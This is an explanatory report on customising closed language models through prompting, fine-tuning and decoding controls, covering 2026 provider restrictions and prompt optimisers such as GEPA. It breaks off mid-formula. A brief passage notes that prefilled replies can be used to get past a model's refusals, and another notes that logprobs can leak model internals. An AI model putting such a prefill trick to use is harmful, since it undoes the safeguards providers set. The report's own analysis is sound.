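# Prompting, fine-tuning and decoding-time control for closed AI models

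## What can an outsider change in a closed model?

A closed model is an AI model whose maker keeps its weights private. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model writes. Everyone else uses the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send it requests and receive its output. The most capable language models of 2026 are closed. People who build on them often want behaviour that differs from what the maker shipped. To get it, they can change the model's input (prompting), its weights (fine-tuning), or the way software picks its output (decoding-time control).

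An insurer might have wanted GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, to sort customer letters into the firm's own categories, reply in a fixed layout and follow a house style. A few years earlier, the firm would have downloaded a small model such as Google's BERT and trained it further on old letters. It cannot do this with a model that it can reach only through an API, a limit that *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) calls the fine-tuning bottleneck. Customised versions of GPT-4 did exist, but only OpenAI could produce them, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for those versions and for GPT-4 itself. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) raises the same problem with the newer models GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

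### How a language model writes

A language model handles text in chunks called tokens. In English, a token can be anything from a single character to a whole word, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. Common short words are usually single tokens. A longer word may split into several, such as "com", "put" and "ation" for "computation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*).

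From the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, a list of tens of thousands of entries or more. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they have no fixed total, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. According to Microsoft's *Core concepts of LLMs*, the loop ends when the model produces a special stop token or the text reaches its maximum length.

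Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "late" with a logit of 2, "early" with 1 and "full" with 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model will write "late" about two times in three.

Now the user sets a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit before the draw. A bias of −2 on "late" lowers its logit to 0. The exponentials become 1, 2.72 and 1, so "early" is now the most likely word, with a probability of 0.58. The other two have 0.21 each.

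The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between the logits and concentrates the probability on "late", while a temperature of 2 halves the gaps and spreads the probability out. Dividing by 0 is undefined, so at a temperature of 0 the software picks the token with the highest logit. A related setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

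| Setting | "late" | "early" | "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logit bias of −2 on "late" | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 1.)

Logit bias can change how the tokens rank by probability, which temperature never does. It also leaves the odds between all the other tokens unchanged. The bias of −2 divides the odds of "late" against any other token by $e^2$, or about 7.4, while "early" stays 2.7 times as likely as "full". Because the model computes each token from the text before it, a single changed draw can change the rest of the answer.

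### Three places to intervene

The logits ($z$) are a function of the text so far ($x$) and the weights ($\theta$), written $z = f(x, \theta)$. Prompting changes $x$ and fine-tuning changes $\theta$. Decoding-time control leaves both alone and changes the logits after they are computed, how the next token is sampled, or which of several finished answers is chosen.

A prompt is everything the model receives before it begins to write. Developers normally put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages. OpenAI calls these instructions developer messages on its newer models, and its API reference page *Create chat completion* describes them as instructions for the model to follow regardless of what the user sends. An instruction that the railway's trains run ahead of schedule should raise the logit of "early" after "The train was" but have little effect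 on it in a sentence about lunch. A prompt can also contain worked examples, from which the model picks up a task without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The whole prompt must be sent with every request, and it takes up part of the limited length of text that the model can process at once.

Fine-tuning is further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs and the desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those outputs more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods depend on gradients, which show which way to adjust each weight. The trainer can adjust all the weights, or keep them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents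 the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables.

Adapters reduce the computing resources needed for training, but only a closed model's maker can run that training. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* points out that even LoRA has to send gradients back through the model's internal computation, and outsiders have no access to it.

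*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as a landscape and the writing of an answer as a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and a further method, activation steering, deflects the path midway by adding a vector to the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. Ordinary API customers can't access those numbers, so steering is mostly a technique for models with public weights. The landscape picture also explains why some methods are easier to undo than others. Deleting a prompt or detaching an adapter restores the old behaviour at once, but a trainer who has changed all the weights needs a saved copy of the originals.

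Decoding-time control includes temperature, top-p and logit bias. It also includes constrained decoding, in which a separate program works out at every step which tokens a formal grammar allows next and rules out the others, so that the output must be, say, valid JSON (a standard format for exchanging data). Other methods combine the large model's logits with those of small models. Proxy-tuning, for instance, shifts the large model's logits by the difference between those of a small tuned model and those of its untuned version. The crudest technique, best-of-N, needs no logits. The user draws N complete answers and keeps the one that a scoring function rates highest. OpenAI lets a user request up to 128 answers at once and bills for the tokens in all of them.

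Logit bias looks like the most direct of these controls, but it applies to tokens rather than words, which limits it in ways that are easy to miss. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes effectively ban a token or guarantee it. OpenAI notes on its help page that a leading space or capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, that a banned word can still appear as a different sequence of tokens, and that biasing a fragment also affects other words containing it. Token IDs also vary between models, so biases set for one model may affect the wrong tokens in its successor.

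A deeper limit is that the bias is the same at every step. A railway that suppresses "late" also suppresses it in "the late train to Leeds". Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, work out what the ideal correction would be. Their goal is to maximise a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another (here, how far the adapted model has moved from the original). The best amount to add to the logit of token $y$ at a given step is then

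$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for the finished text, $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the average runs over all the ways in which the original model might complete the text after $y$. That quantity depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. A fixed list of biases can equal it only if the pattern across tokens is the same at every point of every text, up to a constant that softmax cancels. The condition may come close to holding for a wish like "finish sooner", where the same few closing phrases help almost everywhere, and Cohen and colleagues pick out brevity and formatting as natural uses. It fails for any instruction with an "if" in it.

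### The ladder of access

What the API accepts and returns determines which of these methods a customer can use. The table is ordered from least access to most.

| What the user gets | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Text only | Prompting of every kind; best-of-N with the user's own scoring function |
| Sampling parameters (temperature, top-p) | More varied or more predictable output |
| Logprobs for a few tokens | Confidence scores; re-ranking of the likeliest tokens; a rough form of proxy-tuning |
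| Logit bias | Banning or favouring chosen tokens |
| Full logits | Proxy-tuning proper; constraints and sampling algorithms of the user's own design |
| Training run by the provider | Fine-tuning on the user's data, by the methods the provider offers |
| The weights | All of the above, plus any training method and activation steering |

A user who can only send prompts to a closed model can still train a guide model, a small model that writes advice or instructions for the closed model case by case. This works because the advice reaches the closed model as ordinary text. *How to Train Your Advisor* takes this approach.

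Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities. In the train example they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the original logits, each minus 2.41. A complete list of logprobs would work as well as the logits, because softmax ignores a constant added to every token. But APIs return only the top of the list. The maximum in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* is 20 tokens per position. That is plenty for checking how confident the model is in one category over another, but limited for proxy-tuning, which *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines over the entire vocabulary. The paper also adapts the method to a case with only five logprobs per step.

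*Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) distinguishes read access to the distribution (token probabilities) from write access (logit bias). A provider can grant one without the other. Fine-tuning is also a separate permission, so a provider might well train a model on a customer's data but return no token probabilities from it. Permissions also differ between models from the same provider. OpenAI cautions that support for its parameters varies, particularly on newer reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Providers can also withdraw permissions. In May 2026, OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning, starting with organisations that had never used it.

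Providers have a reason to limit access to logprobs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use them to reconstruct architectural details that companies treat as trade secrets, such as the width of a model's internal layers. Access to activations and gradients carries greater risks, up to the recovery of some of the weights.

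Much of the literature classifies access by colour instead, but definitions of the colours vary. Black-box access nearly always means sending inputs and seeing outputs. The meaning of "grey-box" varies more. In *BBox-Adapter* (2024), it means access to output probabilities only. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) extends it to limited views of the model's inner workings, and classes both fine-tuning and access to the weights as white-box. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve white-box for full access to the internals and training with a custom loss function (the quantity that training minimises). A "grey-box method" might therefore need five logprobs or an entire training run, so it is safer to ask which permission it uses.

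### What users want to change

The insurer's order for GPT-4 bundled several requests together, and they place quite different demands on a method.

Format, such as valid JSON, dates in one style or an answer under 200 words, is the most mechanical thing an outsider can change. A program can check it, and much of it depends on which tokens may appear where, so decoding-time control handles it well. Tone is harder to define. No single token makes a letter courteous, and judging the result takes a human reader or another model. Zaib and Alhazmi (2026), in *From Instruction to Output*, accordingly see decoding methods as suited to word choice and length, with little flexibility over tone or the organisation of a text. They consider prompting wider in range and fine-tuning more consistent.

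Improving task skill means getting more answers right on a particular job, such as assigning letters to the correct category. The user often has past cases with known answers, which can serve as prompt examples, training data, or a test of whether the results improved. The job may be a single task or a whole domain, such as medicine or programming, where the model needs to improve at many tasks at once.

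New facts, such as the insurer's current price list or events after the end of the training data, have to come from outside the model. A prompt can include the price list, while fine-tuning has to store it in the weights. A fixed logit bias cannot supply it, because one number per token cannot express that the price of flood cover went up in March. A decoding method can supply such a fact only by drawing on another source, such as a small model trained on recent text.

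Policy covers what the model should agree to do and what it should refuse or hand over to a person. The insurer may want the model to give no legal advice and make no promises about payouts. Unlike tone, policy is something some customers will try to talk the model out of, so average compliance is a poor measure. A rule that holds in 99 conversations out of 100 may fail in the one that ends up in court. The maker has also trained policies into the model, including refusals of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold these policies, so a company that wants to change only the format or tone may shift them too.

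## Which closed models can be tuned or steered today?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the strongest closed models, and as of December 2026 none has announced open sign-up for fine-tuning its best one. OpenAI is closing its training service. Google is extending its own, but only to its mid-range and smaller models. The only Anthropic model on Amazon's list of tunable models dates from March 2024. Decoding-time control has also shrunk, so customers now lack several kinds of access to the models where they would most want them.

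The table includes prefilled replies, a control between prompting and decoding. The developer writes the start of the model's answer, such as an opening brace for JSON, and the model continues from there. If an entry gives a month, that is the date of the list it is based on.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | GPT-6 Astra line | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2; Mythos 5.2 for verified organisations |
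| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon (July 2026) |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | o4-mini (May 2026); GPT-5 through Microsoft, by invitation | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite (August 2026) | None announced |
| Sampling parameters | Unsupported while reasoning is on, which on GPT-6 Astra is always | No effect on Gemini 3.6 and 3.8 Flash; on the removal list for Gemini 4 | Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject non-default values; Haiku 5.5 can too |
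| Logprobs | Unsupported while reasoning is on | Not in the Gemini 4 migration guide | Not in the migration guide |
| Logit bias | In the API reference, but not in the GPT-6 guide | Not in the Gemini 4 migration guide | Not in the migration guide |
| Prefilled replies | Not in the GPT-6 guide | Unsupported on Gemini 3.8 Flash; on the removal list for Gemini 4 | Haiku 5.5 can reject them |

### OpenAI winds down its training service

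OpenAI did not offer self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-4 in 2023, but later offered it for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. A customer uploaded training data, paid for the run and received a private model name to use in API requests.

By May 2026, users in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* could find only the GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. They could find no GPT-5 models for either method, although OpenAI had been selling those models since August 2025. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only to customers it invites.

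OpenAI is closing fine-tuning in three stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Models they have already trained will remain usable until OpenAI retires the base models.

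That last assurance now covers only about eight days of use for a customer who starts a tuning job just before the deadline for new jobs. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027, and tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base models. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy gives generally available models at least six unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity through its sales team to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

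Reinforcement fine-tuning may already have ended in practice. In the May thread, one user noted that o4-mini was due to shut down later in 2026. OpenAI no longer lists the model among its upcoming retirements, which suggests that the shutdown date has passed and that no model is left for self-serve reinforcement fine-tuning.

Suppose the insurer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to sort its customer letters. It now has until mid-January to move, and OpenAI recommends switching to untuned GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family. The insurer can't carry over the trained weights, but it keeps its old letters and their correct categories. It can use some of them as prompt examples and the rest to check whether Luna sorts letters as well as the tuned model did.

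OpenAI's published timeline gives no reason for any of this. A customer posted passages of OpenAI's email in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, but they contain only the dates and the terms for existing models. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and a user in the other thread suspected a shortage of computing power. Both explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

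### Google extends tuning, below the top tier

Google, by contrast, expanded fine-tuning that autumn. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised fine-tuning became generally available, meaning ready for production use, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October. On 2 November Google let customers run their tuned models through its global endpoint instead of only through American or European ones. On 4 November it let them reserve processing capacity for those models. On 20 November it added tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, its newest Flash model. It also began offering checkpoints saved partway through training and let customers continue training models they had already tuned.

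Reinforcement fine-tuning is available on fewer models. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, the customer supplies prompts, without example answers, and a reward function to grade the outputs, and the service trains an adapter. In August 2026, it was available only for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, through a beta version of the API. In September, Google Cloud added a preview to its web console, where the reward function can be Python code or another model that judges the outputs. A customer can start with supervised training and then switch to reinforcement, which would suit the insurer if it had a few hundred example letters and a program to check new ones against its rules.

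Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) on its cloud platform between 13 October and 18 November, but had not announced tuning for any of them by 23 November. The launch notes cover file formats, caching and reasoning levels in some detail but do not mention tuning. It may come later, as it did for 3.8 Flash, which Google released on 2 September and opened to tuning eleven weeks afterwards.

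How much such a delay matters depends on the task. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and replaced it with 3.8 Flash less than three weeks later. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, rose from 81.6% to 90.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the score slipped from 45.7% to 45.4%. A firm that tunes an older model for command-line work therefore has to close a large gap before it does better than the untuned newer one.

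Availability also depends on which of Google's two services the customer uses. The tuning described here is part of the cloud platform for businesses. On the separate Gemini API, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 October and began sending requests for it to 3.6 Flash (Google, 2026). Eleven days later, Google announced general availability of tuning for 3.5 Flash on the cloud platform.

A tuned Gemini model doesn't carry over to the next version either. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells customers to test the new model untuned first, since its better output may mean that an application no longer needs tuning. If it still does, they have to run a new tuning job, starting from the default training settings because the old ones are unlikely to give the best results. Testing first is reasonable and inexpensive. This advice is the closest thing in either company's documentation to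 an argument that better models make fine-tuning less necessary, though Google is still expanding its tuning service.

### Anthropic offers one old model, through Amazon

Customers who want to tune a Claude model have had to use Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that offers models from several makers. In July 2026, the list in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* had fifteen entries. The only Anthropic model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model whose identifier is dated 7 March 2024, and AWS would tune it in only one region.

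Nothing since then points to a change. Anthropic launched five models between 22 September and 9 November: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give long lists of the models' features and restrictions, but the lists don't include fine-tuning.

The Bedrock list also includes Amazon's own closed Nova text models, such as Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite, so a firm that insists on training a closed model can choose between Amazon and Google. The remaining text models are from Meta's Llama family, whose weights the firm could download and train itself.

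### The sampling settings disappear

Providers have also been removing temperature, top-p and logprobs, each in a different way. Customers who never meant to train a model might still have relied on them.

Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 sets temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits the draw to the k most likely tokens) to a value other than the default. Most of Anthropic's software libraries still define these settings to support older models, so a program can pass its automatic checks and then fail when it calls the API. The change reached the small models on 7 October with Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic warns that code written for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, can break for the same reason.

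For Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommended leaving the sampling settings at their defaults. On 21 July, Google formally deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released that day, ignores custom values for them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Gemini model that customers can tune, also ignores them. Google Cloud tells developers to remove the settings from requests to all four Gemini 4 models, but doesn't specify whether leaving them in causes an error.

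An ignored setting is arguably worse than a rejected one. In a blog post on the change, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that a request can remain valid even though the application has lost a control it relied on. A developer who sets the temperature to 0, expecting the model always to write "late" after "The train was", gets no warning that the software is still drawing at random. Google's documentation is also inconsistent. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 0.95 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The migration guide tells developers to delete these settings, but near its end it suggests experimenting with them.

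OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and every request for logprobs unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so these controls are unavailable on those two models.

This limits methods that need token probabilities. The user has to choose between the model's reasoning and access to its token probabilities, and for a hard task the reasoning is usually worth more. The version of proxy-tuning that needs only five logprobs per step could still be tried on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but it cannot run on GPT-6 Astra.

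It is less clear whether logit bias works. OpenAI's API reference describes it, and the GPT-6 guide does not list it among the settings to remove, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI warns that parameter support varies on reasoning models. A developer should test it on the exact model before relying on it. Google's and Anthropic's migration guides do not mention logit bias.

Gemini's closest substitutes for a logit bias were the frequency and presence penalties, which make tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text. They reduced repetition, but developers could not choose which tokens to penalize. Gemini 3.8 Flash returns an error for both penalties, and Google tells developers to delete them in its checklist for Gemini 4.

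The same checklist rules out asking for more than one answer per request. Best-of-N still works, because the user can send the request N times. But the user can no longer raise the temperature to make the N answers more varied, so the method depends on how much variety Google's sampling produces.

### Prefilled replies and other ways to force an answer

Prefilling was popular because it steers the reply directly. If the reply already begins with an opening brace, the model is very likely to continue with JSON, and if it begins in a character's voice, the model tends to stay in it. Gemini 3.6 Flash returns an error when the last turn in a request belongs to the model, as it does with a prefilled reply. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* and the Gemini 4 checklist both tell developers to delete prefilled turns. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a prefilled reply can make the API reject the request.

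How much this affects developers depends on what they used prefilling for. In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, one developer wrote that structured output, where the developer supplies a schema for the answer to follow, partly replaces prefilling for JSON. The developer found no equivalent for continuing a text from an exact point. The insurer mostly wants fixed layouts, so it would hardly notice the change, but a novelist who wants the model to finish a half-written sentence would.

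Anthropic used to let developers force a model to call a tool they had given it, such as a search function or a customer database, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error for such requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic recommends letting the model decide whether to call a tool and using a strict mode for the calls it does make.

The other restriction affects the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks, which the developer's program sends back with later turns of the conversation. The API rejects a request that includes a reasoning block if the program has since changed the system prompt, the list of tools or any message before that block. Developers can still write whatever prompt they like at the start of a conversation.

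In place of the old settings, the providers offer control over how much the model reasons. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each have five effort levels, from "low" to "max", and the Gemini 4 models have three or four. Google Cloud presents its levels, together with schemas, as the way to make output more predictable now that temperature is gone. Effort levels are not equivalent to temperature, which changes the odds of every token by a known formula, as in the train example. An effort level changes how long the model works, by a method that only the provider knows. Two runs at the same level can still differ in wording, and the developer has no temperature setting to lower.

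### What the providers give as reasons

Google is the only one of the three to explain the loss of sampling settings in its guides, citing quality. In May it said Gemini 3's reasoning was optimised for the default settings. Google Cloud now says, more strongly, that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". The argument is reasonable up to a point, because temperature applies to every token, including the hidden reasoning, so a value chosen to make an advertisement livelier could also disrupt that reasoning. But this supports setting a sensible default, or applying temperature only to the final answer. It doesn't explain why a developer who accepts the risk should have no choice.

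OpenAI's GPT-6 guide links the restriction to reasoning without explaining the link, and Anthropic's migration guide gives no reason for it, so other explanations are possible. Researchers had already shown that outputs such as logprobs can leak facts about a model, but none of the three companies' migration guides gives that as a reason.

Watermarking may be another reason Anthropic prevents developers from changing the sampling settings on some models. Some Claude models add a watermark to their text, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise it later. In its release notes, Anthropic warned on 3 November that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts sampling settings, might lack the watermark if the developer has changed them. Such watermarks commonly work by nudging the choice of tokens, so custom sampling could plausibly interfere. Anthropic has not given this as its reason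 for restricting the settings.

Safety might explain the limits on prefilled replies, because a user can try to get past a refusal by writing the first words of a compliant answer. The developer who complained to Google assumed a similar reason for the change, which is also conjecture, and proposed restoring the controls for verified, paying customers. The same post wrongly described Gemini as the only major API without control over sampling. Anthropic had already been rejecting custom sampling values since Claude Opus 4.7.

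## How far can a prompt go?

Every customer can write the prompt, even when they can't change the model's weights or temperature. How well prompting works depends on what the prompt contains and how closely the model follows it.

### What goes into a prompt

The simplest prompt contains only written instructions. The insurer might list its letter categories, define each one and explain where to put a letter that fits two. Adding a few sample letters, each labelled with the correct category, makes it a few-shot prompt. Examples can show a habit that nobody at the firm has put into words, such as how staff treat a letter that makes a new claim while complaining about the last one. According to Zaib and Alhazmi, even a few good examples have improved translation and dialogue, though they make the prompt longer.

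Prompts used to hold few examples because models could read only a few pages at a time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, which let Agarwal and colleagues give it hundreds or thousands of examples per prompt in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Scores rose on tasks including translation and mathematics. With enough examples, the model even learned to apply sentiment labels that the researchers had swapped.

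Many-shot prompting has since become a baseline for newer methods. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, as many training examples as would fit in the prompt. On AppWorld, where an agent (a model that works through a task by calling software) uses simulated apps such as email, the average score rose from 42.4% to 46.0%. On two tests of financial analysis, the average rose by only half a point.

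Developers usually add retrieval for facts that change, such as the insurer's price list. A search program finds the passages most relevant to each request and pastes them into the prompt. When the price of flood cover goes up, the firm replaces one document and the next answer can use the new figure. But if the program finds last year's list, the model will probably quote last year's price. Some questions also need several searches, because the first result shows what to look for next.

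Agents also read instruction files. A programming agent may open a file named AGENTS.md, which lists a team's conventions, and load "skills", files that explain how to do particular jobs. All this text ends up in the prompt, including parts the user may never have seen.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Writing prompts by hand is slow, and the writer usually looks at only a few failures. *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser that uses a language model to do this work. The optimiser needs only some cases and a way of scoring the answers, so it works through an ordinary API.

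1. The developer divides the cases into a learning set and a validation set and supplies a first prompt, which can be a single line.
2. The target model attempts three cases from the learning set. GEPA records the traces, meaning everything the model wrote on the way to its answers, including its tool calls.
3. A scoring function gives each attempt a number and, where possible, an explanation. For a program that failed, this could be the error message. For the insurer, it could be a note that the letter belonged under complaints.
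4. A model reads the prompt, the traces and the feedback, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. The target model tries the same three cases with the new prompt. If the score improves, GEPA adds the prompt to its pool and tests it on the whole validation set.
6. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool to revise next and repeats the process until it has used up its budget of trials. It then returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

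The "Pareto" part of GEPA is its rule for choosing which prompt to revise next. Suppose prompt A gets letters 1, 2 and 3 right, B gets 3 and 4 right, and C gets only 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every letter and better on one. It then chooses between A and B at random, with odds of 3 to 2, because A has the top score on three letters and B on two. An optimiser that always revised the best prompt would abandon B and lose whatever in B worked on letter 4. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, while always revising the best one gained 6.1.

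The prompts GEPA produces are long and specific. For one task that needs several searches, the starting prompt was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. According to GEPA's version, the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and the second should look for the missing one. For example, if the first result gave the population of a parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

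Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement fine-tuning that judges each answer against others to the same task. GRPO had 24,000 trials per task, while GEPA had between about 1,800 and 7,100. The scores are percentages for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding the evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
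| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking personal data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (obeying unusual constraints on the answer) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA's average lead is about 6 points. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer trials comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 trials. This efficiency makes sense because an error message can show the learner what to fix, whereas a score shows only how well an attempt went.

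But nearly all of GEPA's average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two search tasks. On the other four, GEPA was ahead by less than one point on average. GRPO won on AIME by 6 points, but that is only nine answers out of 150, because the test has 30 questions, each asked five times. GRPO trained only an adapter in these runs. When the researchers used it to train all the weights on a version of HoVer, GEPA kept a similar lead. They ran the comparison on a small open-weight model, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning on a much stronger closed model would compare.

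GEPA also worked on a closed model, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that chooses instructions and examples together, reached 58.7% with prompts up to nine times as long as GEPA's. The GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total.

An optimised prompt can partly replace retrieval. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for a new AMD chip. At first, its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Retrieving passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. GEPA then produced a single prompt that reached 26.85% without any retrieval while the model worked. During optimisation, the feedback could include manual passages relevant to each error, so the useful parts could be written into the prompt. This approach is better suited to information that rarely changes, such as a stable manual, than to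 information that changes often, such as a price list.

### What later tests of GEPA found

Replications in 2026 have mostly confirmed that GEPA can produce large gains. They have also shown that simpler methods sometimes do as well, and that the results depend heavily on the starting prompt.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran GEPA on the same six benchmarks and found a gain of 11.4 points on Qwen3 8B. Chen then tested a much cruder method that shows a model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt, and scores that prompt on validation cases. It repeats this many times and keeps the best prompt, without studying failures. On GPT-4.1 mini, the crude method matched GEPA's average of about 61% with 55% fewer trials. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and led on LiveBench-Math, while the crude method did better on IFBench, PUPA and, after an unusually large number of trials,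 HoVer. Chen ran each method only once on that model, so the gaps on individual benchmarks may be partly luck. For sorting letters, the insurer would do well to try the crude method first.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer open-weight reasoning models. On 250 problems from MATH-500, GEPA raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and that of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from finishing answers in a form the scoring program could read. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it returned the one-line prompt it had started from.

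The HotpotQA result may differ from the original paper's because the tests were set up differently. Agrawal and colleagues had the model write its own search queries, which GEPA's prompts improved. Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with every question, including two that contained the evidence, so there was no search to improve. In a pilot that started from a carefully written prompt, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt, a rival optimiser, found a better one. Gains measured from a one-line prompt may therefore overstate how much an optimiser would help a firm that has already worked on its prompt.

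Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how easily an optimiser can fool its user. It tries many prompts on the same validation cases and keeps the winner, and some prompt will win by luck even if none is truly better. The expected size of that lucky lead is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

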